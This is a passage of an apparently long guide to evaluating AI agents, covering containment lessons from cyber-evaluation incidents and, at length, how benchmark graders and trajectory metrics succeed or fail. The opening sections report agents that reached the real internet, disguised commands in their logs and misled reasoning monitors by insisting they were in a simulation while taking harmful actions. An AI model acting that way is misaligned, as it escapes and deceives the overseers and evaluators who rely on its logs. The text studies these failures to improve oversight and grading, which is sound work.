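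The logs may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't set out to check it, so the discrepancy is unresolved. Evaluators can reduce the risk of relying on inaccurate logs by recording network traffic and executed commands where the agent can't alter them, then comparing those records with the transcript.

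A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the transcript is intact. Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that there was no real harm. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably.

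### What the organisations changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training it. It now requires high-risk agent code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts go to staff around the clock. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is plausible but a claim made in hindsight. Staff had received the June alert and let the run continue, so the pause rule may matter more than the extra alerts.

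Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside evaluators and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the company resumed them. Outside evaluators must use a sandbox with no internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before the real runs, they should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision. During the runs, a live monitor must end any exercise that goes outside its stated scope.

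The prompt must state the limits on the agent's access as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access", an open connection makes that statement false, and the agent then has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, and AISI is adding similar checks. An unsolvable task normally just lowers an agent's score, but in these evaluations it also encouraged agents to look for solutions outside the test.

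METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents too. According to The Decoder, the investigators would trace how an agent's reasoning developed and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

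### Realism and the safety of third parties

The argument for allowing internet access is that real attackers have it. Developers use these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. An agent that can't download an ordinary tool in a sealed test may look less dangerous than it is, and developers could then choose safeguards too weak to protect the public.

Simulations also leave doubt about how an agent would behave outside them. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often they would do the same to a real company.

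The argument against is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it and may not find out. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Evaluators also repeat these tests many thousands of times, so even a rare behaviour is likely to appear. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties before a more serious incident occurs.

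All three organisations have moved towards blocking internet access unless a test needs it. AISI will require evaluators to justify access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Anthropic will consider exceptions for unreleased models after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Evaluators should bear this burden because, unlike strangers on the internet, they can limit the danger.

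A sandbox with no direct internet connection still needs monitoring. OpenAI's package service was meant to let agents install software without going online, but agents got online through it. Evaluators fill simulated networks with convincing companies and websites. This realism adds another risk, because an agent that strays onto the real internet has fewer clues that it has left the simulation.

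## Scoring the outcome

Auditors have found outcome-only graders that fail good work or pass bad work, and in some benchmarks these faults affect a quarter or more of the tasks.

### Comparing the database with a goal state

In τ-bench, each task has a goal state, which is what the database should contain after an agent has followed the policy document and dealt with the simulated customer's request. An evaluator can produce the goal state by running a reference trajectory on a fresh copy of the database. When the conversation ends, code compares the agent's database with the goal state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the two amounts Mei Davis wanted to know. The run passes only if both checks succeed.

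The comparison is fair only if each task has one correct ending, so the customer's script has to settle every choice in advance. Without Mei Davis's preference for the larger saving, for example, an agent could reasonably choose either the return or the exchange, and the grader would fail one of those choices.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a different method for the telecom tasks, which they built from small faults. Each fault is defined by three kinds of function. A set-up function creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode on the customer's simulated phone. A solution function fixes it by switching airplane mode off. An assertion tests a condition that must hold at the end, such as the phone having service, and a run passes if every assertion holds. The team combined faults from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks and chose 114 for the benchmark.

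Assertions allow for more than one good ending, but they miss anything nobody thought to assert. An agent that got the phone working and also moved the customer to a more expensive plan might pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use these tests. The checklist requires the goal to cover every state a successful agent could reach, and the grader to also check data the agent should have left alone.

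Unwanted changes are a particular risk in AppWorld, where the agent writes Python code to operate imitations of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps' data consist of 370,000 rows in 101 database tables, describing roughly 100 fictitious people. The benchmark has 750 tasks, and *Position* (2026) reports that they use an average of 9.5 different functions each, with the output of one call often serving as the input to the next. Since the agent's code can contain loops, one wrong line could send a payment to everyone in an address book. AppWorld's tests therefore check that the agent made the changes the task required, and fail the run if it made any others.

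Scores on the τ-bench family have risen quickly. In 2025, Barres and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74 percent of retail runs, 56 percent of airline runs and 34 percent of telecom runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page now lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning the best agents score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. According to a wiki article on τ-bench, the maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026, with corrected tasks, spoken conversations and a new banking domain. In June 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the top score on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page, at 72.9 percent. The page listed only four models, and nobody had independently verified their scores, so 72.9 percent is a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do.

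### Testing code, files and answers

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. For each report, the project's maintainers have already accepted a fix with accompanying tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch an agent that breaks something else while fixing the bug. The agent gets the bug report and the old code but can't see the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them.

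For agents that operate a computer through its screen, graders inspect whatever the task should have changed. Anthropic's example is OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work whose scripts examine files, application settings, databases and interface elements. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, checks a shop's records to confirm that an order exists, because the agent could reach a confirmation page without placing the order.

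Graders that match text can misjudge written answers. If the expected answer is "$40", a grader that requires identical text will reject "40 dollars", while one that searches for "$40" anywhere in the reply will accept "I can't refund $40". Zhu and colleagues warn against both mistakes, and against graders that accept a reply listing every possible answer. In 2 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6 percent of its retail tasks, an agent could pass the answer check by printing the whole database, because the output would contain the expected text. A model judge handles differences in wording better, but evaluators need to test its accuracy before they rely on it.

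A grader can also give partial credit. Anthropic recommends this for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately. In that example, the credit has to come from the trajectory, because the database looks the same as if the agent had done nothing.

Partial credit for the outcome works when a task requires several separate changes. For example, an agent might fix four of a telecom customer's five faults. The remaining fault might still leave the customer without service, so an evaluator who reports partial credit should also report how many tasks the agent fully completed.

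### Four passes and one failure

For the refund task, the goal state is the starting database plus one $40 refund for the right order. Runs A, B, D and E end in that state, so they pass. Run C fails because its database contains no refund.

Run E shows why many designers prefer to score the outcome. Its calls don't match the reference order, but they follow the shop's rule, and the grader could pass it without a list of acceptable sequences. Anthropic advises against requiring specific tool calls in a set order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. PayPal's *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* leaves reference trajectories out of its scenarios for the same reason.

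Some evidence also suggests that calls that change data deserve the most attention, because they affect the outcome directly. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified, separating actions that changed the environment from actions that didn't. Each additional deviation in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent in τ-bench's airline tasks and up to 96 percent in its retail tasks. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because a benchmark that compares databases will usually fail an agent that has written different data. The result therefore doesn't prove that careless reading is harmless.

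Run B also passes, because outcome scoring checks only the final result, even though the run broke a rule on the way. A run that reaches the right outcome while breaking a rule is called a corrupt success.

### Good work that fails

A grader can fail an agent for finding a good solution that the designers overlooked. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic reports that this gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the run failed the test as written. Anthropic made the model, so it has an interest in this interpretation, and an airline might prefer an agent that doesn't use loopholes in its policy. Either way, failing this task doesn't show that the model was unable to help the customer.

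Corrections to CORE-Bench and a less restrictive scaffold together raised Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 95 percent. The grader had been penalising the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible.

Agents can fail a task because they followed its instructions. METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent might save a correct script and still fail because the tests checked a file path that the instructions hadn't given.

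Other failures come from the environment. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark was built. This lowered the score of a leading open-source agent on that section by 28 percentage points.

A task can also fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had reviewers look for customer mistakes that made a task impossible to complete, and found them in 13 percent of airline, 12 percent of retail and 6 percent of telecom conversations. They attribute the lower telecom figure to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

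### Bad work that passes

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scored 38 percent on τ-bench's airline tasks, where it should have scored zero. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent. The do-nothing agent passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, so the goal state is identical to the starting state, and an agent that sends an empty reply passes without looking up the ticket or applying the rule. The same fault affected 6 percent of the retail tasks.

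Evaluators should keep tasks that test whether an agent will refuse a forbidden request, even though an agent that does nothing can pass them. They could require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't allowed. They could also publish the score of a do-nothing agent beside the others, so that readers can see how much of each score can be earned without doing any work.

Graders for technical tasks can also pass agents that should fail. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. To detect this attack, the grader searched the database log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause. An agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured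 success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, had a similar problem. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Programs that would have broken on other inputs passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. An agent could get an undeserved pass in either benchmark without deliberately attacking the grader.

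Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had outcome checks that didn't reliably indicate success. Seven also had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it.

The maintainers of some benchmarks have since repaired them, finding more faults in the process. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton's leaderboard now bases its main results on the other 26. Older airline scores are hard to interpret because they include the faulty tasks. The documentation for τ³-bench, in *tau2-bench*, credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues for more than 75 task fixes. The maintainers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions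 and corrected constraints that no agent could meet.

### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty grading after experts had reviewed it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three checking each one independently. The 500 problems they kept became SWE-bench Verified. Progress on the benchmark later slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test.

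In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

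One problem required a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Another problem came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The tests checked all three fixes, although the description mentioned only one of the bugs.

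The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 had difficulty solving. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 in this review.

Strict tests also give an advantage to agents that remember the original fix. An agent whose model saw the pylint repair in training may know the required name, while an equally skilled agent without that knowledge would have to guess it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench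 Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken.

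The auditors again found overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. They also found misleading instructions and tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose thin tests as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. The two reviews disagreed most about this fault, perhaps because an incomplete fix that passes is harder to spot than a correct fix that fails.

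An 80.3 percent pass rate means that agents passed some of the broken tasks, because no agent could have scored much above 70 percent if all of those tasks had been impossible. Thin tests would explain some of these passes, and so would guessing or remembering what a strict test required. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

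*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, classifies 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. This figure is lower than OpenAI's estimate but compatible with it. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks an agent can pass with an incomplete fix, which the audit's count would leave out.

### Repairing the grader

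Evaluators can catch many of these faults before they test any agent. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and running it through the graders. If the solution fails, either the task or a grader is broken. For the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, software automatically applies the solution steps and confirms that the task remains unsolved until the last step and that every assertion then holds. For the refund task, the shop could replay run A, which should pass, and run C, which should fail.

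To find out whether a grader is too strict, an evaluator needs another correct solution from someone who has read only the instructions. The reference solution won't reveal this fault. The maintainers' own fix for pylint, for example, passes the pylint tests because the tests were written to go with it. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run, and suggests asking whether those experts could pass the task themselves.

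An evaluator can check whether a grader is too lenient by giving it runs that should fail. One agent could do nothing, another could print everything it can read, and a third could pay the 40 dollars but also delete the customer's address. If any of these runs passes, the grader needs more work.

After agents have attempted the tasks, the evaluator should review any task that none of them passed. When a frontier model fails a task on every one of many runs, Anthropic considers a broken task a more likely cause than an incapable agent. Some tasks are just hard, but a person can usually tell whether a task is hard or broken by reading a few trajectories.

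Tasks that every agent passes deserve the same suspicion. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at an attack that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10 percent after the team blocked direct access.

An evaluator who reviews only failures will mostly find graders that are too strict, and fixing them will raise scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it began with problems that o3 often failed. Reviewing a random sample of passes as well would help correct the imbalance. After any repair, the evaluator has to regrade the earlier runs, or repeat them if the task has changed, before comparing old agents with new ones.

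## Comparing the trajectory with a reference

A grader has to examine the tool calls to catch the missing identity check in run B. The method that takes the fewest resources is to have code compare the calls with a reference trajectory. Evaluators have several measures for this comparison, some of which give run B a perfect score.

### Matching the calls

Exact match is the strictest measure. A run scores 1 if its calls are the same as those in the reference, and 0 otherwise. Definitions of "the same" vary. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares only the names of the tools, so a refund of 400 dollars would match a reference refund of 40. When a task's calls don't depend on one another, the reference is an unordered set.

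If the comparison requires the same calls in the same order, only run A matches the reference. Runs B and C are missing calls, run D has two extra calls, and run E makes the first two calls in reverse order. These four runs all score 0, so an evaluator who sees only the score can't tell a harmless change of order from an unverified payment.

Inclusion is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called at least once. It is 1 for run A, 0.5 for B, 0.75 for C, and 1 for both D and E. This happens to separate the acceptable runs from the other two. But inclusion does not account for order, so an agent that paid first and verified the customer afterwards would also score 1. It also weights every tool equally, so an agent that skipped only the identity check would score 0.75, the same as one that skipped only `check_policy`.

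*TRAJECT-Bench* separately measures whether the argument values the agent passed to each tool match those in the reference. It checks only the reference tools that the agent selected, as *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) notes. Run C could therefore have a perfect argument score, because the agent never makes the refund call and so the refund amount isn't checked.

Precision and recall avoid this problem by counting whole calls, including their arguments. Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made correctly, and it falls when calls are missing. Precision is the share of the agent's own calls that match a reference call, and it falls when the agent makes wrong or unnecessary ones. Evaluators often combine the two into F1, which is high only if both are high:

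`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Run B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. In run D, the agent made six calls, including all four reference calls, so recall is 1, precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. An evaluator can also calculate F1 over the set of tools used, ignoring repeats, which gives run D a score of 1.

### Counting steps

Two further measures deal with waste. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, a benchmark of financial research tasks, define them as follows:

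`step efficiency = min(T_reference / T_run, 1)`

`redundancy score = 1 − duplicates / total calls`

T is the number of turns. The cap at 1 means an agent gains nothing by finishing faster than the reference. A duplicate is a call with the same tool and arguments as an earlier one, and a redundancy score of 1 means there were no duplicates.

The table gives the results for the refund runs, assuming all the arguments were correct. Each tool call counts as one turn, and the closing message is left out.

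| Run | Exact match, in order | Inclusion | Precision | Step efficiency | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Run B has perfect step efficiency because the agent skipped the identity check. The formula doesn't account for whether a skipped call was necessary. In run C, the agent likewise saved a step by not paying the refund.

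Run D loses marks three times for the same two repeated fetches. If the shop averaged the five columns, run D would come last with 0.60, behind run B, which has an unverified payment, with 0.70 and run C, which has a missing refund, with 0.75.

Some repeated calls are also useful. Suppose the agent in run A had called `get_order` again after paying, to confirm that the refund had gone through. Its precision, efficiency and redundancy scores would have dropped to 0.8, even though the same check might have alerted the agent in run C to its mistake. An agent that repeats a call after a timeout also loses marks. Step counts are useful for comparing the cost of successful runs, but they are a poor way to decide whether a run passes.

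### Agents that look efficient because they do little

Cao and colleagues found the same problem in real agents. They tested 13 models on 800 financial questions, with 247 tools for looking up company accounts, share prices and similar data. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, got a perfect 1.000 for both step efficiency and redundancy, but its F1 for choosing tools was 0.109 and it finished last overall. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.939 and 0.998 on the same two measures, with an F1 of 0.437. These models made very few calls, or the wrong ones, so they had little chance to repeat one.

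FinTrace has nine measures. Code calculates tool F1, step efficiency and redundancy. A model judge gives marks out of five for the other six: whether the calls were relevant, whether their order was logical, whether each turn made progress, whether the agent used the data it retrieved, whether the final answer was correct, and how good that answer was overall. The overall score is the average of all nine after conversion to a common scale, so more than half of Qwen-3.5-9B's 0.412 came from its perfect scores for step efficiency and redundancy.

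Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.737. Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.896 but averaged only 2.65 out of 5 for the correctness of its answers, while GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 3.00. Use of the retrieved data was also weak, with a top score of 3.23. The agents often found the right figures but reasoned about them incorrectly.

Cao and colleagues made the references in a way that may favour some of these models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every question, and a model judge chose the best attempt. Four finance experts then reviewed all 800 choices and had a model revise the faulty ones. The three models that made the attempts also have the three highest F1 scores in the benchmark. They are strong and might have led anyway, but a model that helped write the references has an advantage if it tends to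 choose the same tools again. The team repeated the judging with a model from another developer and got almost the same ranking. This checks for bias in the judge but not in the references, because F1 doesn't depend on the judge.

Cao and colleagues also trained two smaller models on financial trajectories, and the results show how the measures change when an agent improves. After training, the models made five to seven calls per question, up from about two. The F1 of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.22 to between 0.56 and 0.58, while its step efficiency fell from 0.92 to between 0.85 and 0.87 because it now attempted more of the work each question required.

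A closer match to the reference doesn't guarantee a better result. In the first stage of training, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate good trajectories, and its F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But the share of runs that ended without an answer also rose, from 32.1 to 43.9 percent, and average answer quality fell from 2.00 to 1.93. In the second stage, the team trained the model to prefer reference trajectories to its own weaker attempts. F1 rose only slightly, to 0.64, but the share of runs without an answer fell to 5.8 percent and answer quality rose to 2.71.

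### Indirect requests and longer tasks

Comparing a trajectory with a reference is more useful for finding where an agent goes wrong. TRAJECT-Bench, which He and colleagues built for this purpose, has 1,228 working tools from ten domains such as travel, finance and music. Each of its more than 5,600 requests has a reference trajectory of three to more than ten tools. In the parallel tasks, the calls are independent, like a flight search and a hotel search for the same trip. In the sequential tasks, each call after the first needs information from an earlier one. For example, an agent must find a hotel before it can look up the hotel's details.

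Every parallel task comes in two versions with the same reference trajectory. The simple version states what the user needs, such as hotels sorted by review score. The hard version only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record". Claude 4 matched the reference tools exactly for 84.6 percent of the simple requests and 44.5 percent of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 85.1 and 44.2 percent.

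Inclusion, the share of the needed tools that an agent called, shows that the agents were often partly right. Claude 3.7 found the exact set of tools for only 13.5 percent of the hard requests, but its average inclusion was 55.4 percent.

Some of the drop may come from the references. An indirect request can have more than one reasonable interpretation, and the reference covers only the one its designers had in mind. GPT-5 mini matched the reference for 15.5 percent of the hard requests, but a model judge accepted its final answer for 38.0 percent. It must have reached an accepted answer with a different set of tools for at least 22.5 percent of them. It may have found another valid approach in some of those cases and answered from what it had learned in training in others, which a developer testing tool use would want to know about.

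Scores also fell as tasks got longer, most steeply between three and five tools. He and colleagues see this as the main bottleneck, but exact match would fall with length even if each choice stayed equally hard. An agent that independently chose each tool correctly 95 percent of the time would find the whole set in 86 percent of three-tool tasks, 77 percent of five-tool tasks and 60 percent of ten-tool tasks. The scores of two models, o4-mini and Kimi K2, dropped sharply beyond seven tools. This effect can't explain that drop as easily, because the decline it produces gets gentler as tasks lengthen.

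Reading the failed runs gave more specific explanations. Agents confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. They chose tools from their descriptions without considering which arguments those tools needed. They also made unnecessary calls. When asked for information about Zurich's airport, one agent also fetched the codes of every airport in the database.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* ran a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 720 of the hard requests. To make the test more like current products, the paper hid the tools behind a search function, so the agent had to find a tool before calling it. GPT-5.5 called 68.0 percent of the reference tools and made 66.0 percent of the reference calls with the right arguments. Its precision was only 50.5 percent, so about half of its calls were wrong or unnecessary when judged against the reference.

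The agent then received written lessons from its earlier runs. Lessons from failures raised recall to 71.9 percent and left precision almost unchanged at 49.0 percent. Lessons from successes raised recall slightly less, to 70.5 percent, but raised precision to 56.2 percent. A developer could use this difference to choose which kind of lesson to give an agent, based on whether it tends to miss steps or take unnecessary ones.

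The precision figures should be read with some caution because the sandbox used canned replies and rejected any call outside the reference. An agent that found another suitable tool would have lost marks for that call, and more marks for trying something else after the rejection.

### Which order matters

An evaluator can give partial credit for order. *From Plan to Action* (2026) scores coding agents on how closely they follow a plan to explore the code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it. The score is the size of the largest group of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases. In one run, the agent reproduced the bug at step 1, explored the code at step 5, wrote a fix at step 8 and tested it at step 10. Three of the four phases were in order, so the run scored 3/4. Run E, where the agent also swapped the first two steps, would get the same score.

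Because of its swap, the coding agent hadn't explored the code properly, so it had to keep changing its script for reproducing the bug, and a later edit failed. The swap in run E caused no such trouble, but the formula deducts the same amount for both.

*M^3-Bench* (2025) avoids this by penalising a swap only when one call depends on the other. Run E would lose no marks, since `get_order` works whether or not the agent has verified the customer. But `issue_refund` also works without verification, as run B shows, so an agent that issued the refund first and verified the customer afterwards would keep full marks for order. Nothing in how the tools exchange data reveals the shop's rule, so someone has to write it into the grader.

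### Events that must or must not happen

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference trajectory with two lists of events. Milestones must happen during a run, and minefields must not. The benchmark has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools for tasks such as messaging, reminders and phone settings.

In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the simulated phone has no mobile service because the setting is off. The task has four milestones:

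1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments.
4. The message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

The first two milestones can happen in either order, but the third must come after both, and the fourth after the third. This is a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some events but not others. An agent that tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again can still get full marks, whereas under exact match it would fail because of the first attempt.

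To grade a run, the software takes a snapshot of the databases and the tool calls at every turn. It rates how closely each snapshot matches each milestone on a scale from 0 to 1. A setting has to match exactly, while a message gets a higher rating the more its wording overlaps with the expected text. The software then looks for the best way to pair milestones with turns without breaking the required order, and averages the ratings. The minefields act as a multiplier:

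`score = average milestone rating × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0)`

One minefield task requires the agent to calculate a time difference, but the agent has no tool that gives the current time. Any call to the function that calculates the difference must therefore contain an invented time, so the designers made that call a minefield. GPT-4 made the call with an invented time and scored 0.

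Tasks like this can also reward an agent for being unable to use tools. In the category where a necessary tool was missing, Mistral-7B averaged 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 42.0, even though Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 across all categories and GPT-4o averaged 73.0. Mistral-7B seldom recognised when to call a tool, so it seldom hit a minefield. Lu and colleagues describe such scores as a side effect. As with τ-bench's impossible requests, an evaluator needs to read these scores alongside scores on tasks that the agent can complete.

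The required orders exposed a weakness in the larger models of 2024. On tasks that depended on a phone setting, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. The larger models tended to request several calls at once, even when one had to finish before another could work. For example, if a model tried to turn on mobile service and send the message at the same time, the message would fail.

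Milestones take a lot of work to write. One expert wrote each scenario, and another tried to complete it in the agent's place. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models to check the milestones against correct and incorrect runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark hard to expand. They also left out mandatory confirmation and authentication, which the shop needs to test.

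### Valid alternatives to the reference

The main objection to reference trajectories is that they penalize agents for solving a task in a different way. Anthropic shares this objection. Lu and colleagues raise it against several older benchmarks, but they wrongly include τ-bench, which compares databases rather than trajectories.

TRAJECT-Bench reduces the problem by keeping only one tool where two do the same job, so that there is usually a single correct choice. This makes the scores fairer within the benchmark, but a company's agent may have several tools for the same job, such as three ways to look up an order.

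For each step that requires a tool, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) lists all the tools that would achieve the required effect. Of 4,651 such steps, 15.5 percent have at least two interchangeable tools, and some have as many as twelve. If the steps with interchangeable tools were spread randomly across tasks, about 57 percent of five-step tasks would contain at least one. A grader with a single reference would then risk failing good work on more than half of those tasks, even before considering differences in the order of steps.

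Code can still grade these tasks by checking that the agent called one of the listed tools with acceptable arguments, that any required value appears, that the agent hit no minefield, and that the partial order holds. If the agent used a suitable but unlisted tool, an optional model judge can restore credit for that step.

Exact match has one advantage over such rules. The rules, like the assertions in τ²-bench, miss anything nobody thought to check, such as an agent emailing the customer's order history to a stranger after a correct refund. Exact match would fail that run because of the extra call. ToolSandbox partly addresses this problem with a check that a chosen database hasn't changed between two milestones. The shop could use a similar check to allow any number of extra reads but no extra writes. That check wouldn't fail run D, since `get_order` changes nothing.

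A fixed sequence is reasonable when the procedure is mandatory and only one way of carrying it out is permitted. For most tasks, evaluators should require only the steps that matter and let the agent choose the rest.

### A rule that passes run E and fails run B

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, makes this comparison with little code. Its strict mode requires the exact sequence of tool names. Its relaxed mode requires the expected names in order but allows other calls between them. With the full four-call reference, run E fails in both modes because the agent fetched the order too early. If the shop shortens the expected sequence to `verify_identity` then `issue_refund`, runs A, D and E pass in relaxed mode, and B and C fail.

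This short rule would pass an agent that issued a refund, verified the customer and then issued a second refund, because its calls include a verification followed by a refund. AgentTrustCI can catch the second refund with a separate list of tools that the agent may not call twice. But its trajectory check compares only tool names, so it would also accept a refund issued after the customer had failed the identity check.

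Anthropic's refund example lists the calls it requires but not their order. If the code checks only that all of them are present, an agent can issue the refund before doing the verification and still pass.

A safer rule for the shop combines the calls, their results and the stored data:

| Condition | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer passed `verify_identity` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
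| The order has one refund, of 40 dollars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No refund came before a successful verification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent made no other changes to the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The third condition has to be a minefield if the shop uses ToolSandbox's scoring. With only the verification and payment milestones, runs B and C would each score 0.5, because each reaches just one of them. The minefield lowers run B's score to 0 and leaves run C's at 0.5, so paying someone unverified scores worse than failing to pay a genuine customer.

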